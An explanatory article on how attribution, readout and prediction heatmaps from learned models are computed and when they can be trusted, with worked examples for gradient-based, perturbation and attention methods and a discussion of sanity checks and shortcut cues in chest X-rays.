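# When heatmaps from learned spatial models can be trusted

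## What does a heatmap from a learned model show, and what could make it wrong?

A heatmap colours each location by a number, usually with warm colours for high values and cold colours for low ones. In many heatmaps, the numbers now come from a learned model, which is a program fitted to examples instead of written by hand as a set of rules. Medical software uses heatmaps to show which areas of an X-ray counted towards a diagnosis. Police analysts use them to show where they expect crime, and researchers use them to display what a neural network has computed partway through its work. These heatmaps look much alike, but they are calculated differently and can mislead in different ways.

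### The model underneath

A trained model is a function that takes a grid of numbers, x, and returns other numbers. For a chest X-ray, the grid holds the brightness of each pixel, perhaps 224 rows of 224, and the output is one number for each disease on a list. The score, S(x), is the single output that someone wants to explain, usually the value for one class, such as one disease, before the model converts its values into probabilities.

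Inside the function, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. To set the weights, a training program measures how wrong the output is on labelled examples and computes the gradient of that error, which is how fast the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used an X-ray network with 6,963,081 parameters, the numbers set in training. The same calculus gives the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which many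 heatmaps start from.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers are two common designs in work on images. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, so the same pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Its later layers are coarser than its early ones. In the network of Zech and colleagues, the last convolutional layer was a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell corresponded to a block of about 32 × 32 pixels. Software often computes a heatmap on that coarse grid and then enlarges it, which is why so many published heatmaps show soft blobs. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then mixes information between patches through attention, a set of weights that the network computes separately for each picture.

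### Three kinds of heatmap

An attribution map shows how important each part of an input is to one output of a model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When a network flagged a lesion, they used Grad-CAM to colour the X-ray by how much each area contributed to the lesion score. Grad-CAM combines a layer's activations with the gradients of that score. Each map applies to one image, one model and one output, so a map of the same X-ray for fluid around the lungs could have quite different colours.

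A readout map shows values taken from the network's internal state, such as attention weights or the outputs of a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on 16 million chess games written as strings of moves, with no pictures of the board. Karvonen then fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece, and drew the probes' outputs as a heatmap of where a particular piece, such as the black king, probably stood. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a network with random weights still classified about 75% correctly, presumably because much of a chessboard is easy to guess.

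A reader cannot judge the accuracies shown in a heatmap without a baseline to compare them with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example from a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a move can flip discs already on the board. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" was right about 74% of the time, which is worse than predicting the board from where discs were placed and ignoring every flip. With the categories "mine, theirs or empty", the probe's accuracy rose to almost 99%, far more than placement alone could explain.

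The values in a prediction map are the model's predictions for each place. A predictive-policing system, for example, divides a city into cells and colours each cell by the crime it predicts there. In R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, Jillian Snider calls predictive policing one of the most debated and most often misunderstood policing strategies under review.

Different facts make each kind of map right or wrong. A crime map is wrong if the crimes happen elsewhere, and later records can show this, but only for crimes that are recorded. A chess readout is wrong if the pieces are on other squares. It can also mislead when every square is right, because a probe may extract information that the network doesn't use. An attribution map is the hardest of the three to check because it describes what happened inside a calculation, and there is no crime report or chessboard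 to compare it with.

### What a hot region can mean

Suppose an attribution map for pneumonia highlights one corner of an X-ray. A reader might conclude that changing that corner would change the model's score, that something in that corner is associated with pneumonia in the training data, or that the corner has something to do with the illness. The first is a claim about the model, the second about the data, and the third about the world, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

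The part of an image that helps a model predict a disease label can be far from any sign of the disease. Radiology technicians place a small metal token at the edge of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens look different at different hospitals. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. In that pool, anything that identifies the hospital is evidence about the label. They trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of images from both places. In their sample heatmaps from that network, the token was among the hottest spots.

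A pneumonia detector can use the same cue. Performance is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The detector trained on the pooled images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the pooled test set. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was nearly the same for familiar hospitals (0.739) and unfamiliar ones (0.732).

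The heatmaps that highlighted the token came from the network that identified hospitals, so it is still an inference that the token affected the pneumonia score. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether side markers on X-rays affected a model's COVID-19 score. One of their training sets combined COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with negative X-rays from the NIH, and the markers in the two groups differed in style. Attribution maps frequently highlighted the markers, so the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image and ran the model again. The swap divided the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by roughly 280 and multiplied the odds for the negative image by about a million (changes of −5.63 and +13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had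 significantly smaller effects.

A map that shows the marker in red is therefore right about this model, and also about the data, because the marker's style did predict the label there. It is false as a picture of the disease, because a letter on an X-ray plate plays no part in COVID-19. A shadow in the lung, on the other hand, may matter a great deal to a physician and still lie in a cold area of the map because the model doesn't use it.

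Even as a description of the model, a heatmap shows less than it seems to. In the network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, an average of 35.7 of the 49 image regions could each identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out only after Zech and colleagues subtracted the average heat. The red spot was therefore only part of the explanation, and covering the token would have left the network with many other ways to recognise the hospital.

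### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to evaluate the two separately, because many papers on language models had treated them as one. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Plausibility is easier to measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) measures it by comparing the heat with the known location of a lesion.

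Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation helps users without being faithful to the model. A system colours words in a text to explain a model's answers, but it colours random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with coloured punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that heatmaps are faithful just because people do better when they see them. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all when the stakes are legal, such as when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation.

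Results from real networks are less clear. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained some of the networks with an added objective that rewards stable heatmaps, meaning that when an image is mirrored, its heatmap should be mirrored too. This made the heatmaps more plausible. The hottest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases instead of 27.2%, and the tumour's share of the total heat rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

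Three tests that altered the images and recorded the effect on the output gave mixed results on whether faithfulness had improved. One score improved with the new networks (0.73 to 0.78), one worsened (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better), and one stayed at 0.57. The differences are about as large as the variation between rounds of the experiment, so they show neither a consistent gain nor a clear loss. Earlier work had found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a network uses those parts, a map that puts all its heat on the tumour is less faithful than one that spreads the heat around.

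A heatmap can both mark the right place and show what affected the model's output. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested chest X-ray heatmaps in three ways: whether the highlighted area overlapped the marked finding more than it overlapped misplaced boxes, whether it agreed with radiologists' outlines, and whether covering it affected the output. Ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, but every medical vision-language model in the audit (a model that takes both images and text) failed at least one.

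A plausible heatmap is not a reliable sign that a decision is correct, either. Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so that a uniform map scores 1, and tested whether this ratio separated correct from false alarms. Between 47% and 66% of the alarms were false, depending on the model and the hospital. At the NIH, the AUC for the separation was close to chance, at 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the vision transformer. The margin between the model's score and its alarm threshold did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the ratio carried some information for the convolutional network (0.618), but less than the margin did (0.685). Heat anywhere in the chest is a crude standard of plausibility, and a finer one might do better. The maps did depend on what the networks had learned,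 since they changed almost beyond recognition when the researchers scrambled the networks' final layers, but such a map can still put its heat in a sensible place when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Why there is normally no correct map

Nobody has the correct attribution map for a real photograph or X-ray, so we can't test whether a heatmap is faithful by comparing the two. The correct map would show what this particular network used, and two networks with the same accuracy may use different things. A radiologist can outline a tumour, but the outline only shows where the tumour is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears in the training photographs only in front of trees. A network may have learned to classify the trees, in which case an outline of the bird would be the wrong map to compare against.

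Asking an expert on the network does little to establish whether a heatmap is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to draw the correct map, they would not need the map. A computer can record every multiplication that a network performs, but the record consists of millions of numbers, and a heatmap reduces them to one number per location. The heatmap method determines which information is lost. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should stop looking for perfectly faithful maps and ask how faithful a map is, and for which inputs. Researchers use indirect tests for this, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

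Heatmaps that look right are weak evidence that the method works. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that in many apparent successes the informative object was also the most conspicuous thing in the picture, like a bright figure on the plain background of an old video game. A method that just favours conspicuous things would also seem to work on those pictures.

A heatmap that looks wrong may be accurate. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on those images will learn to classify by the cross, and a faithful heatmap will highlight it. A physician who expects to see the tumour in red will call this a bad map, but it correctly shows that the network is useless because it relies on the cross. A developer who switched to a method that highlighted the tumour would remove the only visible sign of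 this fault.

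## How are attribution maps computed, and what do their numbers mean?

An attribution map assigns a number to every part of the input, but the model returns only one score for each class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many maps could therefore account for the same score. Each method adds rules that pick out one map, and the meaning of the numbers depends on those rules.

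A model small enough to work out by hand shows how. Suppose an image has four cells with brightness x = (1, 2, 0, 3), and the model's score for one class is

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃ + min(x₄, 1)

The last term grows with the brightness of cell 4 until that brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For this image, the score is 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6. The model's formula is fully known, so any difference between two maps of it comes from the methods used to compute them.

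### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, coloured each pixel by the gradient of the score, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows how much it matters, and near any one image a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

For the four cells, the gradient is (3, 1, 5, 0). Cell 3 is black and adds nothing to the score, but it is the hottest because brightening it would raise the score fastest. Cell 4 supplies one of the six points, but it is cold because it is already past the level at which extra brightness counts. This effect, called saturation, is the main weakness of gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates it with the same function, min(x, 1). Smooth functions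 can saturate too. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the pixel, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model with no constant term, this is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In the example, the map is (3, 2, 0, 0). Cell 3 drops to zero because it is black, and cell 2 doubles because its brightness is 2. Cell 4 is still at zero, so the map accounts for only five of the six points in the score.

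Multiplying the gradient by the input also carries patterns from the image into the heatmap. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none there. If black is stored as 0, the heatmap will always be zero on a black ball against a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

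Smilkov and colleagues were mainly trying to remove the speckle in gradient maps. They changed an image by amounts too small to see and found that the slope for a single pixel swung widely, although the network still classified every version correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x + noise)

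The result is the average slope over images close to the original. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

In the example, 20% of the range is 0.6, and SmoothGrad gives almost exactly (3, 1, 5, 0) again. The slope changes only if the noise takes cell 4 from 3 to below 1, which happens in about four copies out of 10,000. Averaging therefore reduces speckle but does little about saturation that extends beyond the noise. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, so the cleaner maps may be no more faithful. The noise can also add errors by pushing pixels outside their valid range. Cell 3 is black, for example, and half of the copies make it darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to such impossible values.

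### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline x′, which is an input that stands for absence, such as a black image. The program blends gradually from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average for each pixel by that pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

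With a black baseline, cell 4 rises from 0 to 3. The score's slope with respect to cell 4 is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so the average slope is 1/3 and the cell's attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The slopes for the other cells never change, and the full map is (3, 2, 0, 1). These numbers add up to 6, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline. Each number is the cell's share of the change in score from the baseline to the image.

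Software takes a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the image and at the baseline. With 20 steps, cell 4 gets 0.9 and the total is 5.9. With a single step, taken at the image itself, the method becomes gradient times input and cell 4 drops to 0. The corner at x₄ = 1, where the slope is undefined, is not a problem. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that networks with such corners get the same attributions as smooth approximations to them.

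The weakness of integrated gradients is that the map depends on the baseline and on the path from it to the input image. The blended images along that path may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's gradients can be erratic there.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of a convolutional network instead of from the pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid Aᵏ, which gives a single weight αₖ for the whole grid. They then add up the weighted grids and replace negative totals with zero:

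Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The heat at a position shows how strongly that position activates patterns that raise the score on average over the image. The map is only as fine as the grids, which were 14 × 14 in the networks studied.

The averaging can also put heat in the wrong place. If the four cells are treated as a single feature map, the average slope is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25, and multiplying every cell by it gives (2.25, 4.5, 0, 6.75). Cell 4 is now the hottest, although its own slope is zero, because it is bright and its weight includes the other cells' slopes. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each position by its own gradient. For the four cells, that gives (3, 2, 0, 0), the same as gradient times input.

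The same fault appears in trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) permanently cut the connections from the lower nine of the fourteen rows in the last grid of a standard convolutional network, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect any score. After training, the network's top five guesses still included the right label for 87.0% of test photographs. Grad-CAM still put heat in the strip that the network could not use.

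Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards from the output to the pixels, one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, where the contribution zᵢⱼ is the input multiplied by its weight:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator or favour positive contributions. A pixel's number is the share of the score that reaches it under the chosen rule.

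LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. If min(x₄, 1) is a single unit, LRP passes that unit's one point back to cell 4, and the map is (3, 2, 0, 1). A network could also compute the term as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₄). At x₄ = 3 the maximum is zero, so the point goes to the constant 1 and the map is (3, 2, 0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because a difference in wiring that never affects the output shouldn't affect the explanation. Sarpong and Commey are less strict and accept that standard rules avoid the problem in some families of networks.

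### Methods that change the input

Occlusion needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image in turn and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The number for a part is the drop in the score when something else replaces it:

Occlusionᵢ = S(x) − S(x with part i replaced)

Replacing each of the four cells with 0 in turn gives the attributions (3, 2, 0, 1). Saturation doesn't hide cell 4's effect here, because setting the cell to 0 moves it back past the point where the response levels off.

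Occlusion fails when parts of the image are redundant. If a score is max(x₁, x₂) and both cells equal 1, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so the map is (0, 0) even though the two cells produce the whole score. The network that identified hospitals from X-rays faced this redundancy in real images, since it could identify the hospital from most regions alone.

RISE covers many random parts at once. It draws N masks in which each cell stays visible with probability p, and averages the scores of the masked images in which a given cell was visible:

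RISEᵢ = (1/N) × Σ S(masked x) × zᵢ / p, where zᵢ is 1 if cell i is visible and 0 if not

With black as the replacement and p = 1/2, RISE gives the four cells (4.5, 4, 3, 3.5) on average. Each number is the model's average score while that cell is visible, so only the differences between cells show importance. Cell 3 contributes nothing but still gets 3, because the other cells add three points on average. RISE also uses a limited sample of masks, which adds random noise to the map.

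LIME uses masked images to fit a simple model g that imitates the network near one input. It chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) × (S(masked x) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is the mask, π gives more weight to masks that change the image less, and Ω penalises complicated models. The heat is each cell's coefficient in g. With a linear g, black as the replacement and no penalty, LIME recovers (3, 2, 0, 1). Its weakness is that the user has to decide which images count as near and how simple g must be. If g may use only two cells and every mask has equal weight, it keeps cells 1 and 2, and cell 4 disappears from the map.

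Shapley values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine that the cells appear one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over sets T without i of |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Here d is the number of cells and v(T) is the score when only the cells in T are present. When absent cells are set to black, the result is again (3, 2, 0, 1). Exact calculation needs the score for every subset of cells, or 16 subsets for four cells. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so image software uses sampling or groups pixels together.

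Shapley values also depend on how v treats absent cells. Suppose the image has a fifth cell that is always a copy of cell 1, and the model ignores cell 5. If absent cells take baseline values, cell 5 gets a Shapley value of zero. Some versions instead define v(T) as the average score among images that match the visible cells. Seeing cell 5 is then as informative as seeing cell 1, so the two share the credit equally, although only cell 1 affects the model. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which version they used.

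### Which maps are specific to a class

All the methods so far start from the score for one class, but their maps for different classes may still look alike. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog to compare Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

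Colours that show only the absolute value of the gradient, as in the maps by Simonyan and colleagues, can also hide a difference between classes. For a class with the score −f, the gradient of the four cells is (−3, −1, −5, 0), so its map looks identical to the map for f.

Attention rollout, a common choice for transformers, is not specific to a class at all. It is strictly a readout map, because it uses the network's attention weights and never the class score. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it to track how information from the input spreads through the layers. For each layer, the program averages the attention weights over the layer's parallel sets, called heads. It then mixes the resulting matrix Ā equally with the identity matrix I, since each patch also carries its own information forward, and multiplies the layers together:

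Rollout = product over layers of (0.5 Ā + 0.5 I)

In a vision transformer, the heatmap usually shows the row for the summary token, the list of numbers the network uses to predict classes. The heat on a patch is the share of the summary token that would come from that patch if information moved only in these proportions.

The function f has no attention weights, so it has no rollout map. Suppose instead that a one-layer transformer computed f, and that its summary token had attention weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) on the four cells. Rollout would give the cells (0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2), with the remaining 0.5 on the summary token itself. Rollout does not use the coefficients 3, 1 and 5, and the map would be the same for every class, a limit that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026)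 treats rollout as a description of the attention weights, not of how the network's internal state changes. Separate evidence is therefore needed to tell whether attention shows what a network uses.

### Why correct maps disagree

The methods that work on f give five different maps for one image and one score, even before the baseline changes:

| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
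| Gradient; SmoothGrad (nearly) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME or Shapley values, from 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, depending on how the network computes f | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Grad-CAM, with the cells as one feature map | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.75 |
| RISE, with half the cells visible | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, from 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |

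The last row replaces each cell with 1 instead of 0. Cell 1 is already 1, so its number is 0. Changing cell 2 from 2 to 1 lowers the score by 1, so its number is 1. Changing cell 3 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 5, so its number is −5, which means that a black cell lowers the score by 5 compared with a grey one. Changing cell 4 from 3 to 1 leaves the score the same, because min(x₄, 1) is 1 at both values, so its number is 0.

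Cell 3 therefore has the values 5, 0 and −5 in different maps, and all three are correct. The 5 means that the score would rise by five points per unit of added brightness. The 0 means that the cell adds nothing compared with black, and the −5 means that it lowers the score by five points compared with a brightness of 1. Similarly, cell 4 adds one point compared with black and nothing compared with a brightness of 1. What a heatmap's values mean depends on the method and the baseline, so two maps can differ even when both are calculated correctly. The Grad-CAM row also follows its formula exactly, but its values are not the cells' contributions to the score.

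Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values agree here only because no term in f combines two cells. They disagree on the score min(x₁, x₂) for the image (1, 3) with a black baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the entire score of 1 to cell 1, because cell 1 has the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the image. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each cell. Occlusion assigns 1 to each cell, because blacking out either one reduces the score to 0, so its attributions add up to 2 even though the score is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, concede that preferring their answer to the Shapley one is somewhat subjective.

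Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance. They recommend checking, before treating such a result as a conflict, that both maps explain the same output, use the same parts of the input and define absence in the same way, and that neither is a rough approximation. If those settings differ, we may learn nothing about the model from the disagreement.

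### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues originally recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and suggested a black image for object recognition. When the baseline scores zero, the map's values add up to the input's whole score, which makes them easy to interpret. In the example, the black image scores 0 but an image of ones scores 10, so the numbers in the last row of the table add up to 6 − 10 = −4.

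More recent advice is to be cautious about a black baseline, because black is a real colour and any pixel that already matches the baseline gets a zero, like cell 3. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. The choice of baseline has a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used 500 photographs to measure how well maps identify the pixels that affect the output, although such measures also depend on a replacement value. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Scores for a variant that takes a different route from the baseline to the image varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

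Researchers disagree about whether the model's output should guide the choice of baseline. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. Their method, which they tested on synthetic data, searches for boundary points and selects one for each input. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) disregards the output. It rejects the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero because some models, such as object detectors, return box coordinates, which a black image doesn't bring to zero. It allows any baseline but holds that the map explains only the difference between the baseline and the input.

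In the four-cell example, choosing a neutral baseline isn't enough to determine the heatmap. Suppose the model raises an alarm when f is above 4. The images (1, 0, 0, 3) and (1/3, 2, 0, 3) both score exactly 4, so both are neutral. Integrated gradients gives (0, 2, 0, 0) from the first, with all the heat on cell 2, and (2, 0, 0, 0) from the second, with all the heat on cell 1. Anyone using a boundary method therefore still needs a reason for choosing one boundary point over another.

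It is better to choose a baseline based on the comparison the user wants to make. For microscope slides with tumours, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baseline from slides without tumours, so the map shows what distinguishes a slide with a tumour from a healthy one. For weather and climate models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests using the usual conditions for the day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast as baselines. It warns against using an overall average that never occurs in nature, since the model may not have learned to handle it.

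If no single baseline stands out, a program can average the maps from many, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as a way to depend less on any one of them. Averaging the maps from 0 and from 1 gives (1.5, 1.5, −2.5, 0.5) for the four cells. This average still compares the input with a mixture of black and grey images, and a different mixture would give different numbers. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the baseline (or the set it came from and the number of samples), the exact output explained, and any change to the signs or scale before colouring. If the caption gives only "integrated gradients", a reader can't tell whether cell 3 should be 0 or −5.

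## Does the heatmap reflect what the model learned, or the picture and the architecture?

A correctly computed heatmap can still show mostly things that the network never learned, such as the outlines in a photograph or the layout of the network's own layers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training data or model. For three photographs, the edge detector's drawings looked strikingly like the attribution maps that some popular methods produced for a trained classifier. The outline of a bird in such a map therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because an edge detector draws much the same outline.

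### Edges from the picture

Even a network with random weights can highlight the edges in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter across a picture, replaces negative results with zero and adds up what remains. To simplify this to a single row of pixels, suppose the brightness is 1 on the left half and 3 on the right half, and the filter has the arbitrary weights (2, −3, 2). In the flat areas, the filter gives 1 on the left and 3 on the right. At the last dark pixel it gives 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5. At the first bright pixel it gives 2 × 1 − 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 = −1, which the network replaces with zero.

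The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to positive results. Away from the edge, this is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 for every pixel, dark or bright. Near the edge, one result is not positive, so its weights are left out of the sum and the three nearest pixels have gradients of −1, 4 and −1. The gradient map therefore marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly.

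Guided backpropagation is especially prone to reproducing the input image rather than showing what the model learned. It discards negative values during the backward pass, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel, and the map loses much of what distinguishes one class from another. Adebayo and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues, who found in a theoretical analysis that the method partly recovers the input image.

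Gradient times input and integrated gradients also copy the picture into the map by multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the gradient with two sets of random numbers and multiplying each by the same image. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when much of the image was black.

### Grids and speckle from the network

Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid adds a pattern of its own. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, blending linearly between cell centres turns a single hot cell of a 7 × 7 grid into a smooth blob 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the picture's width. On a 14 × 14 grid, the blob is 32 pixels wide. The grid determines how large and soft the smallest blob is, even in a network with random weights. A blob that covers a bird's head may come from one hot cell, and its soft border doesn't show where the evidence ends.

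Heatmaps from vision transformers can have square seams instead. The first layer multiplies every patch by the same matrix W to produce the patch's token, the list of numbers that represents the patch inside the network. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of patch p is Wᵀgₚ, where gₚ is the gradient with respect to that patch's token. Pixels on either side of a patch boundary get their gradients from different tokens, so the map can change abruptly there even if the picture is smooth. Because every patch shares W, patterns in W can also repeat from patch to patch. Attention maps have one number per patch, so their block edges follow the patch grid and may not match the edges of objects.

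Other networks produce different patterns. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) reports maps for Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. When the network's weights were replaced with random ones, a checkerboard appeared in the gradient maps. A random network has learned nothing, so the checkerboard can only come from its structure and the way the method computes gradients.

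The speckle in gradient maps has a similar origin. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, point out that gradients in networks that replace negative sums with zero behave statistically much like noise. Gradient times input retains this noise, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average some of it away.

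### Bright spots on empty background

Attention maps from many vision transformers have small, very bright spots in plain background areas. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to tokens with an unusually high norm (the square root of the sum of a token's squared values). They focused on DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images. In its largest version, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They tended to be at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

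Darcet and colleagues then trained linear models to test what single tokens contained. These models identified a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. However, they were far better for describing the whole picture. A model identified the type of aircraft in a photograph correctly 79.1% of the time from an outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns which patches carry little information, discards their content and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

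A bright spot in the sky can therefore be an accurate record of attention, since the summary token does draw on the token in that position. But this doesn't mean the sky matters, because that token no longer holds much information about the sky.

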